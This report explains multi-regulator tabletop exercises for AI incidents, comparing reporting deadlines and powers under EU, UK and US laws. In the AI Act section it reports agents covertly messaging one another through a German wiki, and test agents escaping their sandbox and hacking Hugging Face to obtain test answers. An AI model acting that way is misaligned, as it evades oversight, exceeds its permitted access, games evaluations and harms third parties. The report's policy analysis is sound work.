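# Tabletop exercises for AI incidents that involve several regulators

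## What is a tabletop exercise, and how do regulators' remits overlap?

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do as a fictional crisis unfolds, without moving staff or equipment. Emergency managers, health departments, financial authorities and computer security teams use these exercises to find out whether their plans, legal powers and contacts would work in a real crisis. Some exercises involve a single organisation, while others bring together several public authorities, each with its own remit (the matters over which the law gives it power). Artificial intelligence (AI) incidents often call for exercises with several authorities, because a bank, a hospital and a government office can all use the same AI system but answer to different regulators.

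### The family of exercises

American emergency planners work from a common doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA was still inviting public comment on the programme's paperwork in June 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The doctrine separates exercises in which people talk from those in which they act, and four types of exercise matter most here.

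| Type | What participants do | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans, powers and procedures | Whether people know the plan exists and what it contains | Whether the plan holds up against events |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario and say what they would decide | Whether roles are clear and plans fit together | Whether anyone could do what they promise, in the time available |
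| Functional exercise | Use their real procedures and communication systems against a simulated event | Whether messages arrive and decisions come in time | Whether staff and equipment would reach the scene |
| Full-scale exercise | Send out real people and equipment, often from several agencies | Whether the whole response works on the ground | Rare or very large events that nobody can stage |

FEMA lists three more types of exercise. In a workshop, a group drafts something such as a mutual aid agreement. In a game, teams make moves under set rules and face the consequences. A drill checks one function in one organisation.

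For regulators, the most important step is the one from a tabletop to a functional exercise. In a tabletop, an official says "we would call the ministry", while in a functional exercise the official has to place the call and may find that nobody answers after six o'clock. But planners can only test a written procedure. If none exists yet, a tabletop is the cheaper way to learn what it should contain, though not free. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) puts the usual price of a computer security tabletop run by an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000, and cites advice from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to allow at least three months for planning.

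### One exercise from start to finish

Massachusetts publishes a template for towns that want to rehearse their response to an anthrax attack, the *EDS Operations Tabletop Exercise Situation Manual*. EDS stands for emergency dispensing site, the place where residents queue for antibiotics. The manual is a useful example because it describes a typical tabletop exercise.

Planners start with objectives. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) recommends first settling a "master question", ideally a single statement of the problem that the exercise should solve. The Massachusetts template offers nine sample objectives, such as reviewing how staff hand out medication under the town's plan, and advises towns to pick three to five. FEMA wants objectives that evaluators can measure, such as a city issuing a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first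 notice. A tabletop could establish who is responsible for that alert, but testing whether it goes out in 15 minutes would take a functional exercise.

The template then sets out the scenario, in which the state laboratory confirms that a white powder is anthrax, the people exposed need treatment within 48 hours, and a long line forms outside the dispensing site. The story runs through five modules, from arrival to departure. Each module opens with an update, and the participants then discuss what they would do. In FEMA's *Situation Manual* (2020), a blank form for tabletops of any kind, players talk in groups of similar specialists, and a spokesperson for each group then reports to the full room.

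Players take the roles they hold in real life, so the police chief plays the police chief. Facilitators present the updates and keep the discussion on the objectives. In functional and full-scale exercises, controllers do this work and also stand in for absent organisations. Evaluators record what players say and compare it with the written plans. According to the Massachusetts template, evaluators typically come from the planning committee or the participating agencies, which saves money but means that some officials evaluate their own employer. Methods for assessing players are also underdeveloped. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers on exercises in computing and found only three that dealt with assessing participants.

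An inject is a piece of new information, such as an email, a news article or a telephone call, that moves the discussion along by forcing a decision. In the anthrax scenario, a Spanish-speaking father of three cannot understand the registration forms; later, the floor plan causes a bottleneck and the site falls behind its target. Planners of functional and full-scale exercises also hold some injects in reserve in case players don't do something the planners expected. Tabletop planners would benefit from doing the same because, as Hays and White point out, a whole line of discussion can go unexplored when nobody in the room asks the right question at the right moment.

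As soon as the exercise ends, the players discuss what went well and badly, in what FEMA calls a hotwash. The facilitators and evaluators then hold a separate debrief. The evaluators use notes from these discussions to write the after-action report, which covers the exercise's findings and what needs fixing. FEMA asks them to compare what happened with what the plans prescribed, then keep asking why until they reach a root cause.

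The last step is the repair plan, which FEMA calls an improvement plan. It gives every repair an owner and a deadline. In FEMA's model entry, several organisations that respond to chemical spills in a fictional city are confused about who does what, so the city will hold a seminar to clarify their roles and authorities, with the planning complete in 90 days. A good after-action report has to distinguish between two causes of such confusion. If the organisations have forgotten who holds which power, a seminar is a sensible repair. If the law never settled the question, a seminar will not resolve it, and the repair has to come from a legislature or a written agreement between the agencies.

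### What counts as an AI incident

The most developed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

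- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, a heading that takes in financial loss.

"Use" includes both deliberate and accidental misuse. The definition also covers harm from interactions between AI systems, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

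If someone uses a cleverly worded message to trick a bank's chatbot into sending them customers' account details, that is an AI incident. Now suppose that after an update, a hospital's software for ranking emergency patients starts placing people with chest pain too low on the list, and a nurse notices before anyone is harmed. The OECD classes this near miss as an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly have led to an incident, rather than an incident. The distinction is less useful for exercises, because the hospital's regulator has to decide whether to suspend the software before it knows whether anyone was hurt. For exercises, it is therefore better to define an AI incident more broadly, as an event in which the development, use, failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm or nearly does.

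The OECD sorts AI incidents by harm rather than by technology. Different regulators usually oversee different harms, so one incident can fall within several regulators' remits. The OECD also lets each jurisdiction decide how bad an incident must be to count as "serious", so two authorities can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a serious incident has happened.

### Three ways remits overlap

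Remits overlap both within and across sectors. The bank's chatbot concerns the financial supervisor, because a bank has lost control of its systems, and the data protection authority, because personal details have leaked. If the supplier also sells the chatbot to hospitals, the health regulator has an interest too. Each regulator may have adequate powers over its own part of the problem, but whether any of them has power over the supplier depends on laws that differ from place to place.

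Regulators' remits overlap by territory. The supplier may have its headquarters in one country and run the chatbot on computers in a second, while the customers live in a third. Officials in the customers' country see the harm but may have no way to compel the supplier. Officials in the supplier's home country have that power, but they may have little reason to hurry if they see no harm at home.

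Remits also overlap between levels of government, as is well documented in public health. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 tabletops that they and their collaborators had run with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006. Participants frequently could not agree whether the local department, the state department or the hospital should collect laboratory samples. It was often unclear when a local department should hand control to the state. In many of the exercises, state officials were surprised by how much help the local departments wanted; more rarely, the state took over work that local officials regarded as theirs. These participants all worked in the same field, and mostly under the same state's laws, so they started with much more in common than a bank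 regulator and a hospital regulator would.

### Five problems to look for

Overlapping remits can cause five kinds of problem. The overlap is not harmful in itself, and two authorities watching the same company may catch more than one authority would.

1. No authority has the power. The incident requires a decision that nobody has the power or the duty to take, which is a jurisdictional gap. A street lamp fails on a private lane, and neither the council nor any resident has to mend it.
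2. Several authorities claim the lead. This is a jurisdictional overlap: two or more bodies can take the same decision, and each expects to be the lead authority, the one that coordinates the others. Two sisters each organise their father's birthday dinner, and each waits for the other to cancel.
3. Authorities give conflicting orders. The overlap now reaches the people who must obey. One doctor tells a patient to stop taking aspirin before an operation, and another tells the same patient never to miss a dose.
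4. Deadlines or thresholds do not match. A reporting deadline is the time within which a company must tell an authority about an incident, counted from a trigger that the law defines; an escalation threshold is the agreed condition at which an incident passes to a higher level of response. An airline wants every lost-luggage claim within a week, while the traveller's insurer accepts none until the bag has been missing for three.
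5. Information cannot pass. A law, a security classification or an incompatible computer system forms an information barrier between an authority that knows something and an authority that needs it. A school nurse knows which pupil has a nut allergy but may not tell the firm that cooks the lunches.

One incident can produce several of these problems. After the chatbot leak, the data protection authority might order the bank to delete the stray records while the financial supervisor orders it to preserve everything as evidence, and the bank cannot obey both. Meanwhile, the health regulator, whose hospitals use the same chatbot, may hear nothing because the supervisor must keep the technical details confidential.

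### What talking can and cannot reveal

A discussion exposes such problems because it puts the same question to everyone who might have to answer it. When participants are asked who must order the supplier to switch off the chatbot, silence points to a gap and two confident answers point to an overlap. Planners who work alone seldom get this test. Tom Netzer, an exercise manager quoted in ASIS's *The Value of Exercises* (2008), observed that every agency has its own plan but does not always know how that plan relates to anyone else's. In a few of the exercises that Dausey and colleagues ran, police officers learned during the discussion that they were responsible for transporting the laboratory samples.

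The same format can also hide the problem, since players may assume cooperation that the law does not provide. Planners sometimes tell them to do so. *Bioterror tips for running a tabletop* lists the ground rules for a bioterrorism tabletop in Columbus, Ohio, which included "Assume cooperation and support from other responders" and an instruction not to let existing agency policies limit the discussion. In most of the health department exercises, local participants expected staff from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, to arrive fairly quickly. Players can check that expectation only if someone from the agency takes part, and even then an official's assurance does not give the agency the legal power to act.

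Some standard rules weaken a tabletop in less obvious ways. FEMA's form has all players receive information at the same time, which removes information barriers for the day. It also reminds players that their decisions may not reflect their organisation's final position, so an official can yield the lead in the exercise and contest it in a real crisis. The Massachusetts scenario unfolds at an artificial pace, so players may not notice a mismatch between a short deadline and a long one. These rules exist for good reasons, since people speak more freely when nothing they say will bind them. But a tabletop run under them is much better at finding gaps and rival claims to the lead than at finding conflicting orders, mismatched deadlines or blocked information. To find those, planners have to change the rules, for example by giving an inject to only one regulator and making its officials name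 the law that lets them share it.

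## Who must be told about an AI incident, and who can act on it?

Officials in an exercise can name the law behind a decision only if the planners have worked out which laws apply on that day. For AI, the applicable laws changed several times in 2026. In July, the European Union (EU) postponed some of its reporting duties. In August, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. New York and Illinois start their own reporting schemes at the start of 2027. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose models, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

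A company may now have to report the same AI incident to several authorities, whose powers range from only recording the report to ordering the company to switch the system off. Exercise planners need to distinguish the duty to report from the power to stop a system, because a player who hears "we have told the regulator" may assume that somebody can now act.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include software that scores loan applicants or ranks emergency patients. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental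 rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but on 26 September it released only a draft for consultation (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines in the Act as amended in July 2026. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in each country where the incident occurred. The provider has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or amounts to a "widespread infringement", a breach that harms people in several EU countries. The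 provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

For now, though, this duty applies to almost no systems. It falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment does not postpone Article 73 itself. Systems already on sale by those dates stay outside the Act unless their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

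The maker of the hospital software that placed patients with chest pain too low on the list probably will not have to file an Article 73 report in December 2026. It may not have to in 2029 either, if it keeps selling the same design to private hospitals. If the software is also a medical device, Article 73 will only ever require the maker to report breaches of fundamental rights, and it will report injuries under medical device law. The bank's customer service chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk. If an exercise set in 2026 gave either company a 15-day deadline under the AI Act, participants would be practising the wrong law.

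### The most capable models

A different duty already applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the Commission's AI supervisor) and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The law doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

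An incident in 2026 showed the limits of this duty. For two months, agents built on OpenAI's models used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found the agents, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and the Commission later acknowledged a report but would not say when it had arrived. Nobody has shown measurable harm, and TNW points out that no obvious deadline applies when a model misbehaves without causing any.

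The other case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that in July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models. The agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, whereas Article 55 applies to models on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act still required this incident to be reported, but may not require the same of future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many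 incidents they had had and where these affected the EU.

### Data, cybersecurity and finance laws

Older laws cover many AI incidents without mentioning AI. If personal data leaks, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the organisation in charge of the data 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, and requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Because NIS2 is a directive, each EU country writes its own version into national law.

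Banks follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's reporting rules. A bank must notify its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying an IT incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

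Relief may come from another amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. It would create a single entry point for reports and set a 96-hour deadline under the GDPR. As of 1 July 2026, it still had to pass through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). In November, *Critical System Down* (2026), a conference session at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, still taught the 72-hour rule.

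The UK has left AI mostly to its existing regulators. Organisations must report a data leak to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, and operators of essential services have the same period to report a significant cyber incident to their sector's regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, adds an initial notice within 24 hours. Most of its duties need further regulations before they start, so planners need to check the start dates as well as the text.

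### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Arnold and Llerena write that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically.

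The definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and one of those requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. But with little financial damage and no injuries, it is hard to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under these laws. Their broader objection is that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer often cannot tell whether all the conditions hold until someone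 has investigated.

Federal reporting rules depend on the type of company. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A 2022 law gives critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to tell CISA, the cybersecurity agency, once they "reasonably believe" that a serious cyber incident has occurred. This duty does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect.

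| Law | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident with a likely link to the system | Provider to market surveillance authority, or to AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
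| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | Developer to AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | Leak of personal data that may put people at risk | Organisation in charge of the data to data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | Ban on using the data; deletion; fines |
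| NIS2 | Significant incident in a covered sector | Organisation to national cyber response team or regulator | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Response team: nothing. Regulator: binding instructions, fines |
| DORA | Major IT incident at a financial firm | Firm to financial supervisor | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 of awareness | Changes at the firm; as a last resort, a halt to its use of a critical supplier's service |
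| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a digital product | Manufacturer to national cyber response team and EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Nothing; they pass on warnings |
| UK data and cyber rules | Data leak, or significant incident at an essential service | Organisation to data protection or sector regulator | 72 hours from awareness | Enforcement notices; fines |
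| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in danger | Nothing; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Large developer to the state | 72 hours | Fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SEC disclosure rule | Cyber incident that the company judges material | Listed company to the public, through an SEC filing | 4 business days from that judgement | Nothing about the system; penalties for late or misleading disclosure |
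| US critical infrastructure law (once CISA's rule applies) | Serious cyber incident | Operator to CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Further information |

### One leak, several deadlines

Each deadline depends on when its trigger occurs and how much time the law then allows. Authorities can therefore lawfully receive reports of the same event many days apart.

Suppose that at 10:00 on a Monday (hour 0), a European bank whose shares also trade in New York confirms that its chatbot has given customers' account details to a stranger. The chatbot's supplier also built the underlying model, which is classified as having systemic risk, and the supplier has signed the code of practice. A hospital uses the same chatbot.

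- At hour 5 the bank classifies the incident as major. Its first DORA notification is due at hour 9 (5 + 4), and a fuller one 72 hours after it sends the first, so by hour 81.
- The bank became aware of a data leak at hour 0, so its GDPR report is due at hour 72.
- At hour 48 the supplier establishes that its model was involved. If it treats the leak as a serious cybersecurity breach, its report to the AI Office is due at hour 168 (48 + 120).
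- At hour 60 the hospital finds that patient records have leaked too. Its NIS2 early warning is due at hour 84, and its NIS2 notification and GDPR report at hour 132.
- At hour 96, on Friday, the bank decides that the leak is material. Four business days later is the Thursday of the following week, around hour 240.
- California's deadline never starts, since nobody is hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer.

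These results depend on when each organisation learns what happened. If the supplier takes ten days to connect its model to the leak, its report falls due at hour 360, more than 14 days after the bank's first notification. The meaning of "aware" is also open to argument. European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which can be some time after the first alarm. An American power company that suspects an intrusion at hour 0 but does not reasonably believe one has occurred until hour 30 would have until hour 102 to tell CISA.

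Article 73 is also ambiguous about when its reporting periods start, because they run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware. If a hospital notices a fault on day 0 and tells the provider on day 6, the provider could have either 15 days left or nine. The phrase probably refers to cases in which the deployer has to report for itself, but two regulators could read it differently. The authority then has seven days to take measures, so up to 22 days could pass between awareness and those measures in an ordinary case, 17 after a death and nine after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

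### Who can switch the system off?

The July 2026 amendments made the AI Office the only AI Act supervisor for two groups of systems. The first group is systems whose maker, or a company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in some financial services. The second group is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order its withdrawal. Companies that disobey face penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they do so.

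In the bank example, the AI Office would supervise the supplier, while the bank, as a separate company using the chatbot, would remain under national authorities. A national authority that wants action against the supplier must ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act, while the other deadlines in the incident run in hours. The data protection authority might act sooner by banning the bank from processing customers' data through the chatbot, but this would not help the hospital if a different authority oversees it.

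The amendments also create barriers to sharing information. When the AI Office receives a report on a high-risk system under its supervision, it must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider is based. The adopted provision does not mention the country where people were harmed. The AI Office may use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could make it hard for the Office to help a financial supervisor examining the same failure.

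Instructions can also conflict. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must not change it in a way that could affect later study of the causes without first informing the authorities. A hospital will want the fault fixed at once. The rule requires notice, not permission, so a phone call might be enough, but someone at the company has to know to make it.

The gap is wider in California, where SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to suspend a model. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary of the event. They also warn that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use, even with the federal government, which would usually take charge of a national security risk. The authority closest to a developer can therefore be among the least able to act. None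 of the laws in the table appoints a lead authority for the whole incident. IAPP promised that its conference session would explain which regulator leads when the AI Act, GDPR and NIS2 authorities all claim jurisdiction, which suggests that the answer isn't obvious to practitioners.

### Do escalation rules catch the right incidents?

Even a well-designed reporting duty fails if its threshold excludes the incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem against the rules as they stood in April 2026. It takes 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduces them to eight criteria arranged as a flowchart. An assessor asks whether AI caused the incident, whether similar incidents share a root cause, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. A few dangers,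 such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, count as urgent before any harm occurs. The outcome is "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information) or "discard".

The researchers applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents, varying details such as the number of countries affected. They classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well for harm that builds up. At its peak, the Grok image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Neither problem reached the threshold when assessed one image or one conversation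 at a time. Both were escalated only because the flowchart let assessors group cases with a common cause.

An incident needs level 4 out of 5 to pass the severity test. The paper reports that both of these cases passed as groups, although neither scored above 3 in any single category of harm on the quantified scale, and both scored 3 in several. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have rested partly on judgement, and other assessors might have decided differently. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend repeating the test in tabletop exercises with several organisations. The test covered only ten incidents, assessed by the people who designed the criteria, so it can show that a rule misses some incidents but not how often that would happen in practice.

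The study's criticism of existing laws is better supported, because it rests mainly on their wording. The AI Act and SB 53 usually require a report only after harm is confirmed, but a developer that sees its model give weapons advice may never learn what the user did next. SB 53 has no provision for adding up small incidents, whereas DORA requires banks to combine those with the same root cause. The AI Act's reference to violations of fundamental rights is too vague for an engineer to test against data, while SB 53's $1 billion threshold is precise but so high that a breach harming 10,000 users could fall below it. DORA's thresholds lie between these extremes, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected EU countries.

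Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. One proposal is to monitor the rate of harm and escalate when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require developers to agree on categories and share continuous data, which they do not yet do. Exercise planners can use the idea sooner by spreading one failure over several injects, each too small to report, and seeing whether any player connects them.

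### Channels between governments

When a company is based in one country and the harm occurs in another, someone has to pass information between the two countries' authorities. The AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with other governments that have signed confidentiality agreements. Beyond that, governments rely mostly on diplomacy.

Digital ministers from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met online with the EU on 20 October 2026. As chair, France issued a statement calling for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents involving frontier models and sharing information about them (Akinai, 2026, in the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*). The statement also listed four existing G7 channels: a digital and technology group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance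 ministries, central banks and supervisors, and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. The chatbot leak could plausibly go to any of them. The statement raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate across the channels when a serious, fast-moving development affects several sectors, but the ministers did not create one.

The United States and China announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. For such a channel to work in a crisis, each side needs a named contact, an agreed threshold for using it and permission to pass on what a company has reported in confidence. A functional exercise could test the named contact with little effort. One government would send a test message at 3 a.m. in the other's time zone and record how long the reply takes.

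## What have cyber exercises shown about divided responsibility?

Cybersecurity agencies already run tests of this kind on a much larger scale. Three especially useful series are Cyber Storm in the United States, Cyber Europe in the EU, and GridEx, which covers the electricity grid in the United States and Canada. Financial authorities also hold cyber exercises, and CISA has separately rehearsed AI incidents. All three series include functional play, in which people use their real procedures. In the 2024 Cyber Storm, players stayed at their normal workplaces while controllers ran the scenario from CISA's headquarters, so an unanswered message counted as a finding.

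### How the United States and the EU divide a cyber response

*Cyber Storm IX* (2024), CISA's after-action report on the exercise of that name, describes how a US presidential directive, PPD-41, divides the federal response to a significant cyber incident by task. CISA leads on helping the victim, the FBI on pursuing the attacker, and a centre under the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence. If hackers lock a hospital's records, CISA helps restore them, FBI agents gather evidence, and analysts try to work out whether a foreign state is responsible.

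Each critical sector also has at least one federal agency that looks after its security, and some of these agencies are regulators too. The food sector has two, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

For the most serious incidents, the White House's Cyber Response Group can recommend a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group. This body promotes joint effort among the agencies but does not interfere with their own powers, according to *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, published by the US Army War College.

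In the EU, national governments hold most of the power. Each country has response teams that help victims and regulators that enforce NIS2. The response teams exchange technical information through an EU network, while national crisis managers coordinate through a second network, EU-CyCLONe. Ministers make the political decisions. The Cyber Blueprint, which EU governments revised in 2025, explains how these levels should work together, but it is a recommendation and does not give any authority new powers.

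### The latest editions

| | Cyber Storm IX | GridEx VIII | Cyber Europe 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | CISA | The electricity industry's information-sharing centre, part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Date | Three days in April 2024 | 18–20 November 2025 | 10–11 June 2026 |
| Scenario | Attackers exploit badly configured cloud services, mainly in the food sector | A hostile state attacks the grid with cyber and physical weapons, including drones | Attacks disrupt railways and shipping; ransomware hits transport authorities and ticketing |
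| Participants | Over 2,200 people: more than 100 companies, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states (some as observers), 11 other countries | More than 370 organisations: utilities, government bodies and other infrastructure operators | About 5,000 experts from companies, governments and EU institutions |
| What it tested | Response plans, reporting, federal and international coordination | Emergency plans and recovery | The revised Blueprint and the EU's reserve of incident responders |
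| Findings | September 2024 | March 2026 | To follow in after-action reports |

The participation figures need to be read with care. The European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026) puts participation in Cyber Europe at 5,000, whereas the Swiss NCSC's *"Cyber Europe 2026" exercise* (2026), from a participating national cybersecurity centre, puts it at around 1,000. GridEx grew by nearly half between 2023 and 2025, according to SecurityWeek, but was still smaller than in 2017, when Daily Energy Insider counted roughly 450 organisations at the fourth edition.

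In Europe, more public information is available about what ENISA tested than about how the players performed. The 2026 Cyber Europe exercise was the first EU-wide test of the revised Blueprint. It also required players to follow ENISA's procedure for calling in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. The 2024 edition simulated attacks on the energy sector, and ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* describes its purpose as checking procedures and strengthening communication channels. That description is too general to show whether any authorities disagreed about who was in charge, so most of the evidence below comes from North America.

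Cyber Storm X, the next edition of CISA's exercise, was due in autumn 2026 with 2,000 infrastructure owners and operators, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. Cyber Storm IX is the latest edition with published findings.

### No authority able to act

The clearest case of missing legal authority came from a GridEx scenario in which several drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Utility Dive reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats drones like any other aircraft and grants very few exceptions to the ban on stopping them in flight. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, said that utilities may deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". Players also found that government agencies gave differing guidance on which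 laws apply and which detection equipment is legal.

Some public authority might have been able to bring the drones down, so this may not be a complete jurisdictional gap. But the utilities could not bring them down themselves and did not know what help to expect. In its main recommendation on drones, NERC therefore asked the US and Canadian governments to identify technology that utilities could lawfully use and to clarify what support they would provide. A US defence law signed in December 2025, a month after the exercise, gave state and local police a framework for stopping credible drone threats. NERC did not publish its findings until March, so its report cannot have prompted the law.

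Cyber Storm IX exposed a different weakness, which is that an agency can be given a role without the means to perform it. Federal policy gives sector agencies a growing part in coordinating the response to cyberattacks. Yet companies and the agencies themselves told CISA that, with a few exceptions such as the Department of Defense, these agencies lacked the knowledge and resources to coordinate technical work. AI could make this problem worse. For example, a health regulator may have the power to withdraw software that ranks emergency patients but employ nobody who can tell whether the model caused an error. A planner who checks only the regulator's legal powers would miss this lack of expertise.

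### Several authorities, one incident

Cyber Storm players complained about how many agencies they had to inform. If an attack hits a whole state government, officials may have to report to the Treasury about the tax department, to the Department of Health and Human Services about the health agency, and to two more departments about transport. Players were often unsure which agency to contact at each stage and what help they would get in return. They proposed sending a quick first report to one agency, then fuller reports to the others with later deadlines.

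They also named CISA as the logical agency to receive the first report. This is weak evidence that CISA should have the job, because CISA organised the exercise, collected the feedback and wrote the exercise report. The complaint is more convincing because some of it reflects badly on CISA. Players who reported an incident during the exercise received no follow-up, and foreign partners could not tell which of several CISA offices was their main contact.

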